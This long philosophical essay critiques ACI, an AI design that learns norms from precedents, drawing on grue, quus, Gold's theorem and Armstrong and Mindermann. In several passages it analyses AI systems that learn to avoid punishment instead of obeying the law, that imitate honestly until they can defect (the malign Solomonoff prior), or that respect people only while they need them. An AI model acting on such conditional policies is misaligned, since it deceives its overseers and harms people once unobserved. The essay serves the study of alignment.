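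Pyinya answered that an ACI agent can learn to keep away from the cold, for example, if natural or artificial selection has removed every case of going somewhere very cold. The commenter objected that this didn't address the criticism, because ACI still relied on a caretaker to decide what to teach the agent, when and how. The commenter asked how another AI acting as caretaker would know what was right. The same question would arise for its teacher, and so on without end, so the commenter concluded that ACI couldn't be a universal model of general intelligence.

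Pyinya replied that the caretaker is natural or artificial selection, which works like a filter. AIXI depends just as much on an outside source, because someone has to assign its rewards.

The comparison with AIXI is fair. Hutter's formula doesn't explain why a win at chess should be worth +1, and if AIXI can be a universal model of intelligence without that explanation, ACI can be one without explaining why its examples are right. But this argument defends ACI only as a model of intelligence and leaves ethics outside the model. It doesn't show that the agent acquires ethics, except in the sense that someone could supply ethics through the examples.

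Pyinya also argues that examples may convey norms more reliably than rewards do, because the designer of a reward has to put a value on every possible situation. This overstates the difficulty, since Hutter's rule for chess covers every position in one line. But the argument is reasonable for a cashier's work, because it is easier to show someone what a good cashier does than to write a formula for it. Whoever gives the examples or writes the formula still has to know what a good cashier is.

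The reply about filters is more interesting, because a filter can sort things without knowing anything about them, as a river sorts gravel from sand. If selection produced the examples, we can explain how they got into the record without asking how the caretaker knew which were right, so that regress stops. But the commenter also wanted to know why those examples deserve to be followed, and selection doesn't explain that unless the examples it lets through tend to be right.

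Artificial selection, on the other hand, is done by people, who do have standards. We can ask how they know what is right, and the regress continues through their parents and teachers. Everyone's moral education has this problem, not just ACI's. But people can also decide that something they were taught was wrong, which an ACI agent cannot do because it treats its examples as right by definition.

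The complaint about foresight is only partly right. ACI's mixture includes policies that plan ahead, so an agent that learned from careful shopkeepers might order stock before it ran out. But the agent couldn't foresee that its precedents would lead to harm and reject them for that reason.

### Preferences as expectations

The commenter's alternative was active inference, a theory of how agents perceive and act. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* describes it as a framework with roots in predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. An active-inference agent doesn't maximise expected reward. It chooses the plan $\tau$ with the lowest expected free energy, $G$:

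$$G(\tau)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(y\mid\tau)}\Big[D\big(Q(x\mid y,\tau)\,\|\,Q(x\mid\tau)\big)\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{Q(y\mid\tau)}\big[\ln P(y)\big]$$

$x$ stands for future states of the world and $y$ for what the agent will observe. $Q$ represents the agent's beliefs about both, and $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time in natural logarithms. The first term is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs. The second term contains $P$, a probability distribution over observations that represents the agent's preferences. The agent prefers to observe whatever $P$ makes likely.

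Suppose $P$ assigns probability 0.95 to seeing the customer leave with the right change and 0.05 to seeing the customer leave £2 short. The agent is certain what each action will lead to, so it has nothing to learn. Handing the money back then has a $G$ of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and keeping it has a $G$ of −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the agent hands it back.

The information term matters when the agent can't tell whether the customer overpaid by mistake or meant the £2 for charity. If both are equally likely and a question would settle it, asking has an information gain of ln 2 (about 0.69), while a simple thank-you has none. If $P$ favours neither action's results over the other's, the agent asks. This is an advantage over ACI, which, as Pyinya says, gathers information only when one of its learned policies calls for it.

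The commenter divides intelligence into learning $Q$ (epistemology), learning $P$ (ethics) and minimising $G$ (rationality). On this division, ACI mostly does epistemology. The formula contains no rule for learning $P$, so if we swap 0.95 and 0.05, the same agent will short-change the customer just as reliably. We can turn any reward $r$ into preferences by setting $P(y)$ proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The logarithm of $P(y)$ is then $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the second term ranks plans exactly as expected reward would, and whoever sets $P$ has the same job as whoever sets AIXI's rewards.

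The commenter does suggest where a living thing's $P$ comes from, by connecting ancestral experience to "self-evidencing", which means acting to confirm one's existence in the surroundings that have supported it so far. Pyinya discusses someone whose body temperature is much too high, who could either revise their idea of a normal temperature or cool down. Active inference predicts that they will cool down, because staying alive depends on it. Pyinya easily translates this into ACI's terms, since we and our warm-blooded ancestors have kept our core temperature steady for as long as we have been alive. Both theories therefore trace the preference back to survival, and neither gives a reason to go into an icy river after a drowning child.

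Active inference may also make a mistaken standard harder to correct. Leventov, an independent researcher who favours the theory, describes its agents as having only beliefs, including beliefs about what kind of agent they are, and acting to make those beliefs true. An agent that believes it is an honest cashier will behave like one. But Leventov doubts that such agents would reliably accept correction. One that came to see itself as an active-inference agent might disregard anything people tried to impose that conflicted with this belief. An ACI agent has no such belief about itself, and new examples change its weights.

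### Does survival make an act right?

For natural ACI, Pyinya argues that the record contains only right actions, because otherwise the individual wouldn't exist. *Beyond Rewards and Values* applies this to everything the individual and its ancestors ever did, "at least in their own environments". *ACI 5 From Human AI Co Evolution to the Evolution of Value* uses the phrase "the right thing to do for an agent's existence", which suggests a modest reading where "right" just means "good for survival".

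Even on the modest reading, the claim is too strong. That someone is alive today shows only that each of their ancestors had a child before dying, not that everything those ancestors did helped. Suppose a habit of eating doubtful mushrooms kills 2 per cent of each generation's mushroom-eaters before they can have children, and has no other effect. If half the population starts with the habit, about a third will still have it after 35 generations. All their descendants would have mushroom-eating in the record, where ACI would count it as right. Natural selection also has little effect on how people behave after having their last child, unless that behaviour affects how their children and grandchildren fare.

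The claim is much worse if it is read as a moral one. Many people have ancestors who were conceived by rape. Under natural ACI's rule, those rapes were right, and they are in the record only because they produced children.

Pyinya makes an exception for domesticated animals, because people decide what behaviour is right for them. Some bulldogs struggle to breathe because breeders liked flat faces. Their line survived and the breeders got what they wanted, but that hardly settles whether the breeders should have bred them. The exception also undermines the general rule. If the standard changes whenever somebody else does the selecting, survival doesn't make an act right and is only the standard used when nobody is choosing.

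A commenter under *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function* raised a different objection, that extinctions have precedents too. Pyinya agreed that some species die out, but said this is why organisms today don't carry those species' genes. Every ancestor of a living organism reproduced before it died.

That is true, and it explains why the failures are missing from the record. But the commenter had asked why we should expect this kind of success to last, and the answer doesn't explain that. Any lineage reproduces successfully until its last generation, however dangerous its habits are. Every ancestor of the last dodo reproduced. Dodos nested on the ground on Mauritius, which had no large predators, and this worked until sailors arrived with pigs and rats.

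Even if someone accepted reproduction as the standard, an agent might fail to learn it from the record. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on natural selection and human motives, imagines agents that care only about spreading their genes. They would have no interest in sex with birth control, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets threatened their survival or reproduction. People aren't like this. Natural selection gave us a liking for sugar and sex, which usually led to surviving children in the past, and we still like them when they don't. A predictor that learned from our history would learn these likings too.

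### Functions and moral truth

The philosopher Ruth Millikan offers a better way to get a standard from natural selection. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she defines a thing's proper function by its history. Roughly, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why hearts exist today. Earlier hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't help explain why hearts exist, so making it isn't a function of the heart.

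Under this definition, a thing can fail to perform its function. A diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump. A function also doesn't have to be what usually happens, since most sperm never reach an egg. The mushroom-eaters' habit has no function under this definition, because it didn't help their line survive. Millikan can therefore treat some ancestral acts as mistakes, which isn't possible under natural ACI. However, an ACI agent would have trouble using this definition, because its memory contains only inputs and actions. To find a function, it would also need information about which effects of those actions caused the line to continue.

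Millikan developed the theory mainly to explain how words and thoughts can have meanings and can misrepresent things. It works less well as a theory of ethics. Soon after hatching, a cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, so its foster parents feed only the cuckoo. In Millikan's sense, the cuckoo is doing what it is supposed to do. If a human tendency to distrust strangers spread because it protected our ancestors' families, it has a proper function too, but we can still ask whether we should act on it.

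Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) explains why we shouldn't expect the two standards to match. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, and Street asks moral realists how that influence relates to the independent moral facts they believe in.

If there is no relation, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by a remarkable coincidence. The realist can instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral facts. Street thinks this is poor science because there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they had reason to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and would have done so whether or not there was any moral fact to grasp.

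Natural ACI faces the same difficulty. If moral facts are independent of us, predicting its record perfectly gives it no special claim to be right about those facts. Pyinya could avoid the problem by giving up independent facts and holding, as Street does, that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of people who value things. But then people's attitudes would set the standard, and people can condemn much of what their ancestors did.

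David Enoch developed a reply for realists in 2010. If survival is at least somewhat good, then natural selection, which pushed our ancestors towards judgements that helped them survive, also pushed them towards some judgements that are roughly true. The argument needs no coincidence to explain this, and it would give ancestral examples some authority. But Enoch can't get the premise that survival is good from natural selection, so anyone who uses his argument to support ACI has to bring in a moral judgement from elsewhere, as Hume's rule requires.

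### When people choose the examples

Artificial ACI starts with human judgement, so it doesn't have to find morality in natural selection. In Pyinya's main example, a person operates a robot that makes paperclips in the ordinary world, where it has to get materials by trading with people or by lawful means such as collecting solar power and smelting iron from sand. From recordings of the robot, the agent learns that obeying the law comes before making paperclips. Pyinya says this works as long as the operator is virtuous.

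Requiring a virtuous operator is sensible, but it conflicts with the definition of a supervised stage, under which the recorded behaviour is right whoever the operator is. If the operator's virtue matters, there is a standard that the operator may fail to meet, and someone has to apply it when hiring. The agent can't do this, because it learns what virtue is from the operator.

It is also unclear what to record. *A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI* calls past events and behaviour the only evidence we have about human value. But people's behaviour includes what they say about each other's conduct. Most people have lied, and most disapprove of lying, so an agent trained on what people do would learn something quite different from one trained on their judgements of each other. If the record includes both, it is still unclear which the agent should follow when it acts.

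People also only partly control the record. Pyinya points out in *ACI 5 From Human AI Co Evolution to the Evolution of Value* that people and the environment together determine which actions become precedents, and that we can't always separate their effects. For example, a machine may stop because people reset it for misbehaving or because it breaks down.

Suppose reviewers delete the recordings in which the robot cheats a supplier. Another robot stops at a flooded road to pull someone out of a car, and the water destroys the robot and its recording. Both kinds of conduct are now missing from the record, which doesn't show why, and the agent becomes equally unlikely to do either. Pyinya doesn't treat this as a fault, since on this view an ACI agent learns values from people and the environment without distinguishing between them. But the difference between cheating a supplier and rescuing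 someone is essential for anyone who wants the agent to learn ethics.

Pyinya also predicts that people will abandon machines that don't match their values. People may well do this, but they also abandon machines for being slow or expensive, and they often keep ones that flatter them.

Disagreement among reviewers causes further trouble. Suppose Anna thinks the shop should return every overpayment, while Ben thinks it may keep anything under £5. Anna supplies 60 of the examples with small overpayments and Ben supplies 40, each showing what they would have done. If nothing in the record distinguishes Anna's cases from Ben's, an agent that matches probabilities will return small sums about 60 per cent of the time. Anna would think it wrong the other 40 per cent of the time, and Ben is unlikely to recommend choosing at random either. If the record shows who was on duty, the agent can predict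 the examples better by learning that small overpayments are returned on Anna's shifts and kept on Ben's. Its decision then depends on the reviewer instead of on anything about the customer.

Voting seems an obvious remedy. It works for a single question, but it can go wrong when reviewers also give reasons. Suppose a notice at the till warns that the shop doesn't refund small overpayments. Anna, Ben and a third reviewer, Carol, now agree that the shop may keep £2 if, and only if, the notice gave fair warning and the sum is too small to matter. (Ben now accepts that the shop needs a notice, and Anna still thinks that no sum is too small to matter.)

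| Reviewer | Was the notice fair warning? | Is £2 too small to matter? | May the shop keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each reviewer's are consistent. Two of the three accept that the notice was fair, two accept that the sum is too small to matter, and two still say that the shop must return the money. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this problem, known as the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. An agent that learned from the majority's reasons would keep the £2, and one that learned from the majority's verdicts would give it back. Someone has to decide whether the reasons or the verdicts count, and another vote of the same kind would raise the same question.

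Courts have ways of dealing with this, and *Learning Societal Values from Law as Part of an AGI* proposes using law as a source of examples, because legal precedents come with explanations and lawyers can give further feedback. Law also has public procedures for appointing judges and hearing appeals, which at least partly explain why a ruling deserves to be followed. Law is a more credible source than one operator whom an employer believes to be virtuous. But its authority is still legal rather than moral, since courts that enforced slavery were also following precedent.

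Different groups of selectors may also produce agents that disagree. Pyinya thinks this is bound to happen when groups of people and AI systems are separated, even if they start with the same values, and compares the conflicts that may follow to the arrival of the dingo's ancestors in Australia. Imagine two chains of shops that begin with the same recordings, but Anna reviews new cases for the first and Ben for the second. After ten years, the first chain's agents return every overpayment and the second chain's agents keep the small ones, and each group acts rightly by its own precedents. If the chains merge, the new owners will have to choose between the two records, and they can't use either record to decide.

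## Do the examples settle which rule they follow?

Suppose the new owners choose Anna's record, in which the shop returns every overpayment, and everyone agrees that each entry is right. Many rules would still fit the record, as they would any finite set of examples. Li traces this difficulty to Leibniz, who pointed out that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Solomonoff induction deals with it by giving more weight to simpler rules. This often works well for prediction, but an agent can predict what people do without knowing which rule they meant to follow.

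### Grue and quus

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue". If the cutoff date is, say, the start of 2050, an object is grue if someone observes it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two claims disagree about emeralds first seen from 2050 on. Similarly, in the shop, any examples from before 2050 that fit "hand back every overpayment" also fit "hand back every overpayment until 2050 and keep it from then on".

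Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered this with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before 2050 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our "green" as "grue if observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen". So which rule looks simpler depends on the words we start with. Goodman preferred "green" because people have long used it, and not "grue", to make predictions.

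In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke describes a related problem about a person's own past. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the standard example. Someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "plus" she has always meant addition and not "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Everything she has ever calculated fits both. She can't appeal to the instructions she once gave herself either, because, in the words of Kripke's that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reproduces, they contained "only a finite number of examples". (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke doesn't endorse the argument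 himself. He presents it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him.)

Goodman asks what we should expect of the next emerald, while Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that someone meant addition, and doubts that anything does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that a rule, on the ordinary view, determines how a word ought to be used in future, and not just how somebody will use it. Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) sets out Kripke's argument that knowing everything she is disposed to say wouldn't be enough to find the rule. If she means addition, there is no end to the truths about how she ought to answer, but her dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. If she always forgets to carry, she will say that 68 + 57 is 115, but she may still mean addition and be bad at it.

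### What simplicity settles

A program for quus has to contain the number 57 and the answer 5 as well as a way to add. If the extra parts take 20 bits, quus has about a millionth of the weight of addition. The agent will almost certainly still return overpayments in 2050 if the date also adds 20 bits to that rule. If cashiers do begin to keep the money that year, a single example will rule out the undated rule.

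Simplicity therefore gives a workable answer to which rule the agent will come to predict with, but it doesn't settle which rule the examples were examples of. Given a long record from the woman who forgets to carry, Solomonoff induction will put nearly all the weight on addition without carrying. That rule correctly predicts what she says next, but it isn't the rule she was trying to follow. Kripke considered the reply that addition is simpler than quus and thought it missed the point. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is such a fact here.

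Kripke's "sceptical solution", which he also attributes to Wittgenstein, is that we count someone as adding if her answers agree closely enough with those of the people around her. For an ACI agent, those people would be the reviewers who choose the examples. The reviewers can reject an answer of 115, but they can't use their approval to distinguish between two rules that agree on every answer they approve.

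### Obeying the law and avoiding punishment

Pyinya gives an example of this in *Beyond Rewards and Values*. Like some people, the paperclip-making robot might learn to avoid punishment instead of learning to obey the law. The two policies lead to almost the same conduct until the robot becomes able to cheat the people who enforce the law.

Suppose "obey the law" takes 30 bits to describe and "avoid punishment" takes 25. The 5-bit difference makes "avoid punishment" 2^5 = 32 times as likely as "obey the law" before the agent sees any examples. These lengths are invented, and with other lengths "obey the law" could start ahead. Suppose also that all the examples come from a factory where cameras let the police catch every offender. Both policies then predict lawful conduct with certainty. Each example multiplies both weights by 1, so the odds are still 32 to 1 after a million examples.

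The examples can separate the two policies only if they include lawful acts that nobody could have punished. Suppose that, when nobody is watching, "avoid punishment" gives lawful conduct a probability of one half and "obey the law" gives it a probability of one. Each unobserved lawful act then doubles the odds in favour of "obey the law". If "avoid punishment" starts out 32 times as likely, five such acts make the policies equally likely, and a sixth makes "obey the law" twice as likely as "avoid punishment".

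| Unobserved lawful acts in the record | Odds of "avoid punishment" to "obey the law" | Chance that the agent breaks the law when next unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 to 1 | 48% |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 1 to 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 1 to 32 | 1.5% |

If such examples kept coming, the agent's chances of a wrong prediction on each one would add up to about 2.8, which is within the convergence theorem's limit of ln 33, or about 3.5. So a prior that favours the wrong rule by five bits does little harm if the agent sees examples that distinguish the two rules, but no amount of other data helps without them.

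The number of examples needed also depends on how tempting the crime is. If people who only want to avoid punishment would still refrain from a crime 99 per cent of the time when unobserved, each lawful act is only weak evidence about which policy people follow. It would then take 345 unobserved examples to make the two policies equally likely. The agent would also commit the crime less often, which is somewhat reassuring if the crime is minor, but not if it is murder.

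Unobserved examples are hard to collect, because recording someone is a way of observing them. An operator who knows that her employer will review the recordings has a reason to obey the law even on an empty road at night. Ruth's diary might do better, since she could mention promises that nobody else knew about, though we would have to trust her account. But no choice of recordings can rule out the policy "obey the law in every case that ends up in the record, and otherwise do as you like". It fits every possible lawful record, so the agent can favour "always obey the law" over it only because that rule is shorter.

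### Learning from right examples alone

ACI has a further handicap, because its precedents contain only right actions. Linguists have long studied a similar problem in how children learn grammar. Children hear many correct sentences, but adults seldom tell them which sentences are incorrect, and children tend to ignore such corrections anyway. If a child guesses a grammar that allows all the correct sentences and some incorrect ones, every correct sentence she hears will fit it, so it's hard to see how she would discover the mistake.

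E. Mark Gold made the problem precise in 1967. He treated a language as a set of sentences and asked whether a learner could identify it "in the limit", meaning that after some finite time the learner's guess is correct and never changes again. In his abstract (reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography), Gold distinguishes two kinds of teaching. A "text" presents only sentences of the language, in any order, and includes each at least once. An "informant" presents every possible string of words and labels each by whether it belongs to the language.

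Gold proved that a text isn't enough if the possible languages include every finite language and at least one infinite one, because a text may come in a misleading order. Suppose a learner can identify every finite language. The teacher repeats one sentence of the infinite language until the learner guesses that the language contains only that sentence, as it eventually must. The teacher then adds a second sentence and repeats both until the learner guesses that the language contains exactly those two, then adds a third, and so on. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner keeps returning to guessing finite languages and never settles on the right answer.

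Many cognitive scientists took this result as evidence that children are born knowing a good deal about grammar. One could argue in the same way that nobody can learn what is forbidden from examples of what is allowed, so a moral learner must start with some moral knowledge.

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, show that a learner using Solomonoff induction can avoid the problem. They don't dispute Gold's theorem, but set the learner an easier task. It has to predict well without having to identify the exact language, and common sentences count for more than rare ones. The text must also come from a computable source, which may include randomness, rather than from a teacher who can choose any order.

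Under these conditions the learner can use absence as evidence. Someone who has heard "went" thousands of times and never "goed" can conclude that "goed" is probably not English. This inference would be unsafe in Gold's setting, because a valid text might contain "went" a billion times before the first "goed".

Chater and Vitányi also limit how often the learner guesses something ungrammatical. At each word, let $\Delta_j$ be the probability that the learner gives to words that the grammar forbids at that point. If $K$ is the description length of the source, they state that

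$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j]\;\le\;\frac{K}{\ln 2}$$

The proof treats prediction as a way of encoding the text. Any probability that the learner gives to forbidden words is taken from the allowed ones, so the actual words need longer codes than necessary. If the learner gives 10 per cent to forbidden words, it uses at least 0.15 extra bits on average at that word. The extra bits over an endless text total at most $K$, so with a source of 1,000 bits this can happen at most about 6,600 times. (The proof supports a limit of $K \ln 2$, which is tighter than the one stated. For that source, it is about 693 instead of 1,443.) The learner also never gives zero probability to a sentence that the language allows.

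Part of this carries over to norms. Suppose one policy for dealing with complaints allows eight equally likely responses, including shouting, and a stricter one allows only an apology or a call to the manager, again equally likely. The permissive policy is 10 bits shorter, so it starts with 1,024 times the weight. Each recorded apology or call to the manager has a probability of 1/8 under the permissive policy and 1/2 under the stricter one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the stricter policy by four. Five examples make the odds even, and ten put the stricter policy 1,024 to 1 ahead. The agent has then learned not to shout at customers without ever seeing an example of shouting labelled wrong. Pyinya's judgement function couldn't learn this way, because its hypotheses predicted only the label "right", which was the same for every example.

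The comparison with language is limited, because an act's absence from the examples shows only that cashiers don't do it, and their reasons may have nothing to do with right and wrong. Cashiers don't shout at customers, but they also don't sing opera to them or give away their own coats. The agent would treat all three alike, as things that don't happen at the till. Linguistics has a similar gap, since a sentence with a thousand clauses joined by "and" may be grammatical even though nobody will ever say it. Chater and Vitányi can ignore such sentences, because misjudging a sentence that never comes up does a learner no harm. The agent can't ignore rare cases in ethics, because a fire in the shop matters more than anything else the cashier deals with.

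The theorem also assumes that speakers make no mistakes. If cashiers shout in 5 per cent of the recorded cases, shouting becomes part of the source, and the agent will learn to shout 5 per cent of the time. Chater and Vitányi think the theorem might be extended to faulty input. Their learner is uncomputable, and there is no limit on how much data it may need, so they don't claim to have shown that children learn language like this. For the same reasons, the theorem doesn't show that a real machine could learn norms this way.

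Artificial ACI could get some of the benefits of Gold's informant with little extra work. In its later supervised stages, people already judge which of the agent's actions were wrong and leave those out of the record. They could instead keep these actions and mark them as wrong. The agent would then have some direct evidence of the limits of right behaviour, although the hypotheses would have to predict the marks as well as the actions.

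### Preferences and mistakes

Better examples might still separate the rules in the cases above, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a case in which no further examples of behaviour can help. It studies inverse reinforcement learning and models a person as a reward function $R$, which gives a number to every action in every state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

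Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives. So even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a cashier returns overpayments except when she is tired, when she sometimes forgets. All the pairs in the table produce exactly this behaviour.

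| What the cashier wants | How she plans | What a machine that maximised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to get the right change | Well, but she forgets when tired | Return every overpayment |
| Nothing | She acts as she does regardless | Anything, since all actions are equally good |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Copy her, including the lapses |
| Not to do what she does | She always picks the worst action | Anything except what she does |
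| Customers to be short-changed | Badly, except when she is tired | Keep every overpayment |

Most people would choose the first row, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity would not lead to that choice. Each pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three middle rows are among the shortest pairs because they add very little to the policy. The second, for instance, consists of the policy and a reward of zero everywhere. The last row reverses both the reward and the planner of the first. The two reversals cancel out, so the policy is the same, and they add only a few bits.

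The first row probably takes more bits to describe than each of the middle three, because it must also specify which of the cashier's acts were mistakes. If the policy takes 1,000 bits, each middle row 1,010 and the first row 1,100, each middle row has 2^90 times the weight of the first. No observation of her behaviour can change this ratio, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step only as a conjecture. In support, they mention that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. In one experiment, people changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. They also discuss anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much someone will pay. A full account of a person's mistakes would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

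One objection is that a complete policy already includes what the cashier would say if someone asked her about each lapse. "Believe what she says about her own mistakes" is a short instruction, so the reasonable pair might not be so long. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people's assessments of themselves vary with how and when someone asks. The instruction also assumes that she is honest and fairly good at judging herself, and her behaviour doesn't establish either. They call such assumptions normative and regard their result as an instance of Hume's is–ought problem. People agree a good deal about each other's mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence of shared normative assumptions that a designer could try to build in.

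Pyinya cites this result as a reason not to infer values at all, and ACI does have an advantage here. An agent that only copies the cashier doesn't need to know which row is true, because every row predicts the same actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, compares the situation with two versions of general relativity that make identical predictions. No evidence will ever change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter to a physicist, who can use either version, just as it doesn't matter to ACI which row is true. It matters a great deal to a machine that acts on someone's preferences, because the first and last rows would make it do opposite things.

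The drawback, as with the chess player's blunder, is that the agent copies the cashier's mistakes. Suppose she forgets to return one in five overpayments during the last hour of her shift and none at other times, and that a tenth of all overpayments occur in that hour. Even though the agent never gets tired, it will learn to keep about 20 of every 1,000 overpayments, all in that last hour. A machine that had the first row right would return all 1,000. More examples won't help, because they only make the agent better at predicting her lapses.

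The agent could avoid many of these lapses by always taking the most likely action instead of matching probabilities. Even near closing time, the cashier returns the money 80 per cent of the time, so the agent would always return it. But this works only for mistakes she makes less than half the time. If she usually confuses two similar foreign coins, the most likely action is the mistaken one. The agent would also stop copying her rare acts of unusual kindness.

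Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how good the demonstrator is and how confident we are about her preferences. Someone who copies a decent cashier can expect to be about as decent as she is. A machine that maximises an inferred reward may do better than the cashier, or it may keep every overpayment.

### Doubts about the weights

The choice of universal machine affects all these examples because it determines the description lengths. In the example about the law, each unobserved lawful act offsets one bit. If a different machine made "obey the law" 300 bits longer than "avoid punishment", the record would need 300 such acts to make the two policies equally probable. Chater and Vitányi estimate that the basic machinery of several theories of grammar differs by hundreds or perhaps thousands of bits, which they consider fairly small. That may be small for a child who hears millions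 of words, but not for someone who has to find that many unobserved lawful acts. If all the examples come from the factory full of cameras, the choice of machine permanently determines which of the two policies the agent favours. A machine whose basic instructions contained "grue" instead of "green" would cause the same problem in the emerald example.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has raised a stranger doubt, which the essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out in detail. Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length and not its running time, so a very short program gets a high weight even if it simulates an entire universe with simple laws. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, needs only a few bytes in some programming languages. The essay's guess is that 10 to 1,000 bytes could describe a universe in which intelligent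 beings eventually appear. Such beings might work out that someone elsewhere uses Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could then make an easily described part of their universe show correct predictions for a long time, and a false one when a decision mattered to them. In ACI's case, the program would imitate the cashier perfectly until it could do something that served the beings' aims.

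One objection is that a program that is honest at first and then cheats must be longer than one that stays honest. The essay replies that the program contains only the laws of the simulated universe, and the beings in it decide to cheat by themselves, so the program needs no instruction to cheat. It is very uncertain whether such programs would outweigh the honest ones. The essay's figures are rough guesses, and the beings would need a great deal of computing power to simulate us and could hardly check whether they gained anything by it.

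The agent discards a deterministic program of this kind after its first false prediction, which limits the damage. But one false prediction might be enough to do harm, and if the agent acts on it alone, no demonstration follows to correct it. The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed would have some protection, as long as the cashier's true policy was among its leading hypotheses. A designer could also exclude programs that exceed a time limit, which would rule out most simulated universes but also any legitimate hypothesis that needed more time.

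## Does the learned conduct hold in new situations and at greater ability?

Policies that agree on every example can still diverge once an agent can do things that nobody demonstrated. Pyinya uses the paperclip-making robot to argue that an ACI agent would keep respecting people at that point, while a maximiser would not. The example adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine that pursues only paperclips turns the whole Earth into them.

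### The factory and the far more capable agent

In *Beyond Rewards and Values*, the person who operates the robot works among other people, so the recordings show the robot buying steel, keeping itself in repair and obeying local law as well as bending wire. Pyinya calls these components sub-policies and expects the agent to learn how they fit together, including which one takes priority when two conflict. None of them is the final goal that the others serve, so the agent doesn't obey the law merely to make more paperclips.

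The agent then works alone, with more computing power than any person has. It compares more policies, predicts faster and finds new ways to carry out old policies, so the factory becomes much more efficient.

Pyinya's boldest claim concerns an agent so capable that it could make paperclips without anyone's help, or even if nobody else existed. A maximiser would carry on regardless of what happened to people. An ACI agent would keep to the norms it had learned, because making a few paperclips in the ordinary way and filling the world with them are quite different things to it. The claim requires at least the following:

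- The record supports respect for people in general, and not only for people who are useful.
- The agent can apply that respect in situations that look nothing like the factory.
- Extra computing power leaves the learned norms as they were.
- When the record gives no answer, people get to judge before the agent acts.

The record may not support a general policy of respecting people. In every recording, the robot needs people, because it buys wire from a supplier and electricity from a power company. "Cooperate with people" and "cooperate with people while you need their help" therefore predict the same actions. The operator could add examples of kindness to people who can't return it, such as stopping a noisy press while a neighbour's child is ill. These would count against a policy of cooperating only with useful individuals, but not against a policy of cooperating only while the robot depends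 on people at all. No operator can demonstrate what a robot does when it needs nobody, because a robot with an operator needs at least one person.

The agent's preference for simpler policies helps somewhat here. If the condition "while you need their help" takes 10 extra bits, the conditional policy has about 1/1,025 of the weight. But an agent that matches probabilities draws a new policy for each decision. Once it no longer needs people, there is an even chance that it follows the conditional policy at least once in its next 710 decisions. One such act would matter little at a till, but a very capable agent might need only one to do permanent harm. Always taking the most likely action would prevent this, as long as the unconditional policy kept more weight than the conditional one.

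The operator's norms might not remain the most probable explanation of the record. A policy of making as many paperclips as possible, and working out how, needn't mention people and could well be shorter than a full account of those norms, yet it would cooperate with people while that helped it make paperclips. The evidence against it consists of occasions when the operator gave up paperclips for somebody else's sake. Suppose the norms take 60 more bits to describe and always require stopping the press for the child, while a maximiser would stop it one time in eight, to stay on good terms with the neighbours. Each such act then offsets three bits, so the record needs 20 of them just to make the two policies equally likely.

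ACI is still better than a machine given the goal of making paperclips, which will certainly disregard people once doing so produces more paperclips. An ACI agent disregards people only to the extent that its record leaves weight on policies that do so, and its operator can reduce that weight with better examples.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

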